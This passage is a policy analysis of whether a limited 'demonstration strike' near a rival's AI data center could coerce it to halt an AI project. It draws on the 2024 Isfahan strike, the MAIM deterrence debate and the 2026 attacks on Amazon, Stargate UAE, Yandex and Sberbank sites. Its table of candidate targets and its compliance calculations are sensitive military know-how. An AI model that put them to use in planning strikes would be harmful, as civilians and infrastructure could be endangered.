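In a version of the formula for a demonstration strike, q should rise along with p, because an attacker that cannot hit a defiant rival cannot hit a compliant one either. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker with the means to strike would do so even after it complied. A demonstration that raises p from 0.5 to 0.95 then also raises q from 0.1 to 0.19, making compliance more dangerous as well as defiance. Afterwards, the rival's expected loss is 39 if it complies and 38 if it defies, so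 it defies.

Powerful states might be expected to coerce easily, and the record Pauly collects is poor. Depending on who is counting, American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. Among the reasons that a rival may fear punishment after conceding, he stresses three:

- The attacker may have several demands backed by the same punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief.
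- Other states, or other factions in the attacker's government, may want more and be able to punish the rival on their own.
- A concession may reveal something that leads the attacker to demand more.

Iraq in the 1990s illustrates the result. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its weapons programs and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything, and came to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. Saddam saw little point in cooperating because, as he told his advisers, Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

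Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 after the United States and Britain took more care to reassure it. They kept potential spoilers out of the talks and privately shared what they had learned by penetrating a smuggling network, so that the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, could see that admitting to the program would reveal little. Eight years later, American and British air power helped overthrow him, as any government considering a similar bargain now knows.

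Pauly finds that Iran came to the talks behind the 2015 nuclear agreement only after the period of greatest danger from an Israeli attack had passed, which is hard to explain if stronger threats simply produce more compliance. But in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons work under a severe threat and with no attempt to reassure it. The concession was partial, because some of the work continued in more deniable forms. A concession without reassurance is consistent with the formula. A larger C reduces K/C, so a frightened government will accept a bigger risk of betrayal, as long as q stays below p·r.

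Attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programs have won concessions more often than these cases suggest. Pauly counts 21 such attempts and finds that 15 of them, or 71 percent, produced some concession. He includes temporary and partial concessions, and many of the threats were economic, so the figure is weak evidence about whether a missile strike would work. But it shows that governments sometimes give up part of a program they value highly when threatened.

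An AI project could make each of the problems Pauly describes worse. The attacker might also have quarrels with the rival over trade or territory. To prove that a data center had stopped training advanced models, the rival might have to admit inspectors, whose findings could help the attacker choose its next target.

A further difficulty, which Yoder (2026) suggests in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is that a state growing in power has trouble reassuring anyone. Its good behavior while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. If one state halted its AI project under threat while the attacker continued its own, the attacker might soon be strong enough to break any promise it had made. A coercer has to convince its rival of its resolve and reassure it at the same time, and Yoder concludes that reassurance is generally the harder of the two.

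### Whether restraint can make a promise believable

The best reply to the assurance dilemma is that an attacker's restraint is evidence that it will keep its promise to spare a rival that complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 2021) agree that greater power makes threats more believable and promises less so. But they argue that a reputation for restraint makes the promises more believable without weakening the threats. A state can be known both for punishing defiance and for leaving compliant rivals alone.

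They tested this in March 2018 with 1,028 American respondents, who read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less believable. They trusted the assurances more when China had kept its agreement with Vietnam. They were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

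The survey respondents were not heads of government and had nothing at stake. Still, Cebul and colleagues argue that leaders think further ahead than the public, so leaders should, if anything, pay more attention to what happens after a concession.

A small strike may not show the same kind of restraint as China showed in the experiment, where it kept a bargain after its rival had settled. A state that damages one radar and leaves the nuclear sites alone shows that it can limit an attack, but its rival has not yet complied with anything. The strike is some evidence that the attacker is not determined to destroy the sites whatever happens, because such an attacker would probably not give up surprise to send a warning. It is weaker evidence about whether the attacker would come back later with another demand.

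The restraint that lowers q can also lower r. An observer who sees Israel spare Natanz might conclude that Israel keeps its attacks limited and can be trusted to stop, or that Israel was afraid to go further. These readings have opposite effects on the rival's choice, and the attacker cannot control which one the rival adopts. A clear statement of what would bring a larger attack, and what would prevent one, would help the rival distinguish restraint from fear, but Israel made no such statement after Isfahan.

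### The cost of revealing a capability

A rival convinced by the strike can then start working to make the threat obsolete. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe this trade-off for military capabilities that depend on secrecy. A state cannot deter anyone with a capability it hides, and a rival may not believe in one that the state merely announces. Demonstrating the capability shows the rival what to fix.

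In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret so that the Soviets wouldn't respond by making them quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost.

Green and Long propose that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask how unique it is and how easily the rival could counter it. Washington revealed its intercepts of Soviet air-defense radio after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The ability to listen in was hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to signal a capability they could duplicate, especially if they doubt the rival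 can respond.

A state can also demonstrate a capability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how they did so. By 1988 the CIA had seen no Soviet system for countering stealth.

This problem is less severe for missiles than for secret access to a computer network. Green and Long note that a new missile still works after the enemy learns about it, while a hidden network flaw may be useless once the enemy repairs it. Iran still could not protect its S-300 batteries six months after Isfahan.

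But a rival can reduce p without understanding the weapon. It can add defenses, build stronger walls, or move what it values somewhere else, and it can learn from a demonstration where to begin. With r at 0.4 and perfect assurance, the rival in the example complies only while p is above 0.5. If its precautions reduced p by 0.05 a month from 0.95, it would stop complying after nine months. That might be long enough to obtain a single concession, such as the handover of material, but an attacker that wanted to keep an AI project halted would need the threat to remain effective for as long as the demand lasted.

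### What a demonstration needs in order to work

The rival has to know what the attacker wants. Schelling observes that "stay where you are" is simple, while "go back" raises the question of how far. He adds that a demand to change course also needs a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". Stopping one well-defined activity is easier to demand than general good behavior. "Slow your AI project" leaves the rival to guess how much would be enough, whereas "stop training at this site by 1 June" specifies the action and the deadline. The rival can't infer either from a burned radar, so the attacker has to state both, publicly or in private.

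The rival also has to be able to meet the demand in time. Schelling's example of a bad demand is a threat to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. Political ability matters as well as physical ability. K is very high for leaders who would lose power by giving in, and it is usually lower when they can meet the demand quietly.

The attacker must remain able to carry out its threat, despite the rival's countermeasures, for as long as compliance matters. Schelling writes that when the demand is to stop something and not start again, the attacker needs a guarantee, a hostage, or a threat it can repeat. A strike that relied on a one-time opportunity, such as a gap in air defenses that the rival then closed, would not provide a repeatable threat, even if it were spectacular.

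Finally, the rival has to believe that the pressure will end when it complies. This can be much easier to achieve without a strike, as in a 1945 dispute that Schelling describes. French troops had occupied a part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until the troops left. France depended on the supplies and withdrew. De Gaulle knew what would end the pressure, and Truman could restart deliveries as soon as the troops were gone. An attacker cannot take back a missile, so it has to make its promise to end the pressure believable by dropping the threat of further attacks once the rival complies, and by keeping its allies from carrying them out.

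## What a demonstration strike near an AI data center would involve

The main published proposals for attacking AI data centers would damage the data centers themselves. A strike modeled on Isfahan would instead hit something nearby and leave the data center running. None of the proposals describes such a strike, so its details have to be inferred from the Isfahan case, and some parts of that case have no good counterpart at a data center.

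### What the proposals say

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system might dominate every other state if it alone controlled the system, or endanger them all if it lost control. Under MAIM, rivals have a motive to sabotage any project that seems close to either outcome, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

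The threats escalate from espionage to cyberattacks on the rival's AI project, with physical strikes on data centers only near the top of the scale. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, lists measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI work they considered intolerable and how they would respond, and would work toward inspections. They would also avoid fortifying their data centers in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, because the arrangement depends on every project staying vulnerable.

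The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. But Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state disrupts a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat. They compare this to US action against Iran's nuclear program.

They come closest to a demonstration strike when they discuss a rival that races ahead regardless. Other states would then escalate their interventions to show their discomfort and their willingness to go further. If all other communication had failed, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who collects the arguments on both sides in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise expects a state to start with cyberattacks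 and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. These first steps would set the AI project back a little, whereas the strike at Isfahan did not slow enrichment at all. Both approaches use limited action to threaten more, but nobody in this exchange suggests hitting something other than the project.

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes examines a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, but does not predict when or whether it will arrive. He defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. One of his nine recommendations is that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project.

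Press accounts of the report mention bombing, though its executive summary does not. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and passages on infiltration and cyberattack as other ways to sabotage a rival's AGI. The Chinese portal 中华网, in *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea utterly reckless, says the options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. A French technology site, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

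Stokes recommends rehearsing the decision whether to strike and treats strikes as one option, with a warning attached. Some summaries overstate this. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls strikes a proposal and a recommendation. At an online event in September, however, Stokes did say that the Pentagon and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

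A RAND exercise suggests that a demonstration strike's power to coerce might depend on what advantage the attacker expects its rival to gain from AI. Participants in the scenario behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* debated what it would mean for US security if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered responses that could undermine crisis stability depended on what kind of advantage they thought the first country would gain. An attacker that is unsure whether a rival's lead would last has less reason to carry out the threat behind a demonstration strike, and the rival can work that out too.

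### What would stand in for the radar

The radar at Isfahan was a convenient target for Israel because it was military, it helped protect the nuclear sites, and Iran could eventually replace it. Commercial data centers generally have no air defense of their own, so an attacker would have to pick something else to strike. They have guards and fences to keep out intruders, but any protection from aircraft comes from the country's general air defenses.

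| Possible target | Connection to the data center | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An air-defense battery in the region | It may cover the site | It covers everything else nearby too, so the strike could look like the start of a larger raid |
| A military base near the site | Location only | The rival may see an attack on its armed forces and nothing more |
| Open ground beside the site | Location only, but hard to mistake | It could look like a failed attack on the data center |
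| The site's electricity supply | The data center depends on it | It is civilian, and losing it interrupts the project |
| An unfinished building at the site | It is part of the data center | It is civilian, workers may be inside, and the threatened attack has in effect begun |

The air-defense battery is the closest match to the target at Isfahan. It is military and replaceable, and the public could not easily inspect the damage at Isfahan, which allowed Iran to claim that the weapons were no more than toys. But the S-300 there stood between two nuclear complexes, and Iran had very few such batteries. A large country's air defenses protect cities, bases and factories over a wide area, so its commanders would have little reason to connect a damaged radar with one company's data center. The comparison would be closer if governments stationed air defenses at AI data centers to protect them.

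The electricity supply and the unfinished building are obviously connected to the AI project, but hitting them means damaging civilian property that the project needs. The attacker would then be carrying out a small part of its threat, which is closer to the ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja describe than to the Isfahan strike. Employees, neighbors and customers would notice, so the rival's government could hardly say that nothing had happened.

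How near is near enough? The Isfahan radar was about 20 km from one nuclear complex and 110 km from the other, and both were within the nominal range of the battery's missiles. Without a battery, no particular distance counts as near. What matters is whether the rival's leaders would think of the data center before they thought of anything else in the area. The area grows with the square of the distance, so a strike 110 km away leaves about 30 times as much territory to consider as one 20 km away:

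(110/20)² ≈ 30

Iran's leaders could see the strike at Isfahan as a threat to Natanz, despite the distance between them, because they were already worried that week about an attack on Natanz. For a strike near a data center to convey a similar threat, the rival's leaders would already have to be worried about an attack on the data center, or the attacker would have to name it in a private message.

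Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM could build data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. Remote sites would also leave an attacker with fewer nearby targets for a demonstration strike, perhaps only open ground. But if the data center were the only thing nearby, a strike on open ground would leave little doubt that the attacker was threatening it.

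Some AI data centers are outside the country whose AI project they serve. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these facilities may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A strike near one of them would violate the territory of a third country, whose government might have no power to stop the project.

### The demand and the deadline

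Israel could leave its demand unstated because Iran could comply by doing nothing. An attacker that wanted to halt an AI project would have to say what must stop, where and by when.

The simplest demand is to pause a training run at a named site, but compliance is hard to check from outside. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says that training can use more than 100,000 specialized chips and that a single run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. A site of that size is hard to hide, but its power use does not reveal what it is computing. Answering users' questions with a finished model takes about half as much power as training, according to the same article, so a site that had paused its training run might still look busy. The owner could also resume the run somewhere else.

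Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development with full autonomy. They fear this most because it might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A ban on it is harder to verify than a pause in training, since a company could keep a few people nominally in charge or split the research into pieces that each look ordinary.

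If an attacker demanded that its rival admit inspectors, it could see whether the rival had complied, but the inspectors would need something to measure. In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors already worked at the sites and measured the uranium in kilograms. AI has no comparable agency or unit. Hendrycks and Khoja describe work on verifying chip locations and on AI-assisted inspections as early but promising. They doubt that states will hurry to adopt these methods without pressure, so an attacker might demand inspections that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

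The time available depends on how fast the rival's project moves. David Abecassis, one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose the attacker notices a recursion after one month, prepares and carries out the strike in two weeks, gives the rival two weeks to stop, and needs another month to check that it has. By then, three months have passed since the recursion began. If the recursion takes a year, the demand can still have an effect. If it takes six weeks, it finishes on the day of the strike, before the rival's two weeks to stop have begun.

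A rival government may also be unable to comply that quickly. Iran's government ran its own enrichment program, but private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, as Delaney notes. He expects the US government to take a more active role if China begins sabotaging US projects. Until the government took that role, it would need legal authority to stop a company's training run, and the company might go to court.

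The attacker would need a private channel to send its demand and deadline. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The attacker could use that channel if both governments were still using it after the strike.

Even with a clear demand and a reasonable deadline, the rival may have too much to lose by complying. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by being attacked, because it loses the project either way. In the formula for compliance, K (the loss from giving in) would then be close to C (the loss from an attack). With the values used earlier for a successful demonstration, the rival complies only if K is below 38 percent of C, even if it fully trusts the attacker to spare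 it afterwards.

A smaller demand, such as a three-month pause, could meet that condition. The rival would lose less by pausing than by giving up the project, and less still if the attacker paused too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own, which would make a joint slowdown easier for Washington to accept. But a government that offers to stop its own project can use that offer to bargain, and may not need the strike.

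### Seeing progress, drawing lines and dispersing computers

Critics of MAIM object mainly to its comparison with nuclear deterrence, but several of their objections are stronger against a single demonstration strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that an approaching nuclear missile is usually easy to see, while AI progress may not be. A state could hide a data center or spread the work over many sites. Even when a project is in the open, a rival may misjudge how capable or dangerous the AI is. CNAS similarly warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one.

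Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would reduce the problem. They add that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rival AI projects and that security at most AI labs is remarkably lax. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a general policy, but it helps less with a particular strike, because the attacker has to know what the project is doing both to decide when to strike and to judge whether the rival has complied. After missiles land nearby, the rival will probably tighten its security, which could make the second judgment harder.

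Red lines are also less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that threshold lies. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified what would get one shot down, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful.

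These examples support ambiguity in deterrence, since a pilot who is unsure where the line is can stay well back from it. Compellence requires more clarity, because a company told to stop something it is already doing has to know which activities to stop. If the rival guesses too narrowly, the attacker may mistake confusion for defiance. The strike could show that the attacker objects to something at that site, which would help if the two governments had already discussed red lines, but it could not show exactly what the attacker wants stopped.

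Wildeford and Delaney object that a state can weaken the threat by rebuilding data centers, moving training to another site, or spreading it over many sites, and that a determined government might put some of its computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, because the hardware costs billions of dollars and the buildings are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Protecting the data centers would also take time and money away from the race. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralized so that each side's projects stay vulnerable.

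For now the proponents have the stronger argument, because the largest projects do depend on a few enormous sites. But this is the advantage a demonstration strike would most likely erode. A government that had treated dispersal as an expensive precaution would have a new reason to pay for it, and would probably be less willing to promise to keep its computers in one place.

Delaney nevertheless takes the general idea seriously. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China will then act strongly enough to delay US development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. That estimate covers every kind of sabotage, from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons,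 so a single strike near a data center must have a lower chance of achieving the same effect, probably much lower.

### What the strike would prove

The attack at Isfahan was impressive because a missile got through to a site where Iran had put one of its best air-defense systems. A strike near a data center would rarely be a similar test of the attacker's ability to get past defenses. Data centers are very large buildings at known addresses, and Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 showed that missiles and drones can reach them. A demonstration strike would therefore mostly confirm the rival's existing belief that its data centers can be hit.

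The rival has better reason to doubt whether losing the data center would stop the project. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, that an attack destroys a fraction f of the stock, and that deliveries of new chips continue as before. Counting the stock before the attack as 1, the country would have had 2^t after t years and now has 2^t − f. If its project needs a stock of L, the attack delays it by

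log₂(L + f) − log₂(L) = log₂(1 + f/L) years

Losing a site with a tenth of the country's chips would delay a project that needs twice the country's present stock by less than a month, and losing half of all the chips would delay it by about four months. These estimates are too low in some respects, because they ignore the time needed to rebuild and assume that the government can reassign surviving chips to any project. A company with all its chips at one site would face a much longer delay if nobody lent it others. Still, a rival that has done a similar calculation may conclude that it could continue after an attack on a data center, and a strike near one would give it no reason to think otherwise.

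A demonstration would be more informative against a data center underground or behind strong air defenses, which Wildeford and Delaney think a motivated military project might use. The rival might really believe such a site was safe, and a hit on its defenses would weaken that belief much as it did at Isfahan. But getting a missile past a radar would not prove that the attacker could destroy an underground data center, just as it did not prove that Israel could destroy the centrifuges at Natanz.

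A demonstration strike would also reveal more near a secret site, because the rival would learn that the attacker had found it. That could frighten a government that had relied on concealment. But the government would also search for the spy or technical slip that had given the site away, and the attacker might lose the source it needed to tell whether the project had stopped.

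## What the 2026 strikes on data centers showed

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers during wars. They meant to cause damage, so these were not demonstration strikes. None of them is known to have demanded that its enemy halt an AI project. The attacks are still the best evidence of how owners and governments respond to a strike on a data center, and of how long the damage lasts.

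### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran, Iranian drones attacked sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. The division rents out storage and computing power in its data centers to other organizations, which use them mostly for work unrelated to training advanced AI.

Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that "a drone strike in close proximity" had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from the fire suppression systems did more damage inside. The attacks disrupted about 60 of Amazon's services. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can switch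 if one fails, but the drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE at once.

Amazon at first blamed the outage on connectivity and power problems, then confirmed the strikes late the next day. It could hardly have kept to its first explanation for long because the effects, unlike the damage at Isfahan, were public. People across the Gulf noticed when their banking and payment apps stopped working.

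Iran gave more than one reason for the attacks. Its Fars news agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role such centers play in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the strikes affected this computing. Iran also cited American support for the Gulf's AI industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*.

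Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the attacks on the Gulf monarchies as an attempt to push Washington toward a ceasefire. A ceasefire is the most plausible coercive aim, because Iran also hit airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities in the same countries. The data centers were a small part of a campaign to make the war expensive for America's partners.

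Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain operation with drones again a few weeks later. Another strike followed in early April, a day after the Revolutionary Guard threatened several large American technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon then listed several zones as "hard down" and expected to need several months to restore normal operations, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

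Recovery took longer than that, and for some customers it never happened. In September Amazon said that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

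Two later Iranian claims are much less certain. On 2 April Iran said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but local authorities denied that anything had happened. On 21 July, after that summer's truce collapsed, the Revolutionary Guard said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Iranian state media called this a response to alleged US strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

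Just Security treats the July strike as fact, but BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* notes that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed it, and that Amazon's status page showed no new damage. The page probably wouldn't have shown new damage even if the strike had happened, because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

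The closest thing to a threat against an AI project came in early April. Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI chips under construction in Abu Dhabi, planned to draw one gigawatt and cost about $30 billion. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026.

In a video, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guard said that if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, Iran would respond with the "complete and utter annihilation" of power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology belonging to Israel and to companies in the region with American shareholders. DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026) says this was the first time the Guard had named a particular site instead of listing companies.

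The video included a map of the Stargate site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the map was accurate, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Like a demonstration strike, the map showed that Iran knew where the site was. The attacks on Amazon had already shown that Iranian drones could reach their targets, so a missile near Stargate would have demonstrated little more.

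Iran's demand was also clearer than anything Israel said in April 2024. Iran was trying to deter the United States, which could comply by leaving the power plants alone. That would be a much smaller concession than giving up an AI project, so K in the formula for compliance was fairly low. However, the assurance was weak because Zolfaghari also said that Iran would consider all information technology companies in the region legitimate targets, and Iran had already attacked Amazon.

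No attack on Stargate had been confirmed by 7 April, and the United States had still not carried out its threat against the power plants by 22 May. Both facts are consistent with successful deterrence, but the ceasefire of 8 April explains most of that period more simply.

Iran returned to the idea in October, when its security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. In both cases Iran threatened data centers to seek American military restraint, and did not ask anyone to stop building them.

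### What changed in the Gulf's AI plans

Stargate is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus that the UAE had planned to build on a single 26-square-kilometer site. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising this plan because of the war. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains.

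The first phase was going ahead with some added protection. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review. That statement does not contradict the anonymous accounts. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost. The review began soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, so the April video did not cause it.

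Some private investors became more cautious. The Next Web reported that the chief executive of Pure Data Center Group (Pure DC), a developer, told CNBC the company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East. But in a statement dated 27 April, Pure DC (2026) said that it was "fully committed" to the region, and described an expansion in Abu Dhabi and a joint venture in Riyadh.

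In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to make global investors nervous. Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, says much of the money comes from Gulf governments, which can wait decades for a return. The region still had cheap energy, he says, and was still close to users in South Asia and East Africa. He adds that states often invest more in a strategic industry when someone threatens it, citing Taiwan's chip industry.

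His best evidence is what investors did. For example, the Canadian firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion partnership in Qatar would go ahead. Gulf officials' statements that they would not slow down are weaker evidence, because officials would say this whatever they privately thought. Taiwan is a favorable example, since it has been under threat for decades but no enemy has bombed its chip factories.

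Bloomberg reported more mixed reactions among investors in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026), carried by The Nightly in September. An adviser to data center operators in the region said local investors were undeterred. Some international investors were going ahead almost as before, the adviser said, while others preferred to wait.

The economics had also become worse. The analysts at Just Security estimate that before the war the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the United States. They assume a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. If the insurance rate applied to all of Stargate's $30 billion,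 the premium would be $150 million a year.

On 14 July the Commerce Department lifted restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE, the opposite of what Iran might have wanted. Just Security suggests the administration wanted to get the joint AI investments back on track and to reward the UAE for its vocal support in the war.

Soliman was right that the Gulf governments would not give up. He also recommended spreading capacity over several sites and strengthening them, and four months later the UAE was reportedly planning to do both. The attacks seem to have changed where and how the UAE builds, but not its decision to build. This is a poor result for a state hoping to coerce a rival, because spreading out and strengthening the sites would make the next threat less frightening.

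Soliman is less convincing on defense. He cites figures showing that 93 percent of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95 percent of its 5,208 drones had failed to hit anything by 6 May, and concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible". About 400 weapons still got through. Only a few hit Amazon's sites, but six months later the company had given up on recovering some of the data.

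### How Russia and Ukraine answered each other

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centers in September. On the 23rd, an attack on a Kyiv site used by the internet provider UTELS cut off about 100,000 households. Three days later, a strike forced a data center run by Cosmonova to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

Russia's defense ministry said the centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox". Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry also named two centers, run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, and said they had supplied the Ukrainian army with fast internet.

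Ukrainian Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha instead said that Russia wanted to cut the networks that carry air raid alerts, and the founder of a hosting company whose site Russia had hit said the purpose was to disrupt business and cause panic. These accounts could all be true, because the same networks can serve soldiers and civilians. The joke about a detox suggests that Russia wanted public attention as well as a military effect.

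Ukraine did not give in or stay quiet. In October it struck five Russian sites in 11 days, which ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) dates as follows:

| Date | Site | Owner | Known link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | Houses two of the company's three supercomputers |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | None reported |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Houses the third supercomputer |
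| 14 October | Balakovo, under construction | Sberbank | Planned as an AI hub |
| 18 October | St. Petersburg | Serves the social network VKontakte | None reported |

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and Sberbank, its largest bank, are both leading developers of Russian AI. Yandex said that the strikes had "completely halted" operations at its Sasovo data center and disabled part of the one at Kaluga, and that its Vladimir data center was entirely offline (Benson, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026). The regional governor said that the drone attack on Sberbank's data center at Balakovo had damaged homes and killed one person in the city (The Insider, *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center*, 2026).

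President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged the first strikes, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind," according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. A news report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, inferred from the choice of targets that Ukraine was also attacking Russia's AI ambitions. Three of the five sites had a known connection to AI, but Russia has few very large data centers, so a country choosing targets by size would have hit some of these anyway.

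Ukraine responded in kind but on a larger scale. The three Yandex sites it struck had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, while many of the Ukrainian centers Russia had struck were providers' facilities in Kyiv, some of them in office buildings. Ukraine had limited its losses by keeping important data on servers in allied European countries, whereas Russian law requires companies to store their data in Russia.

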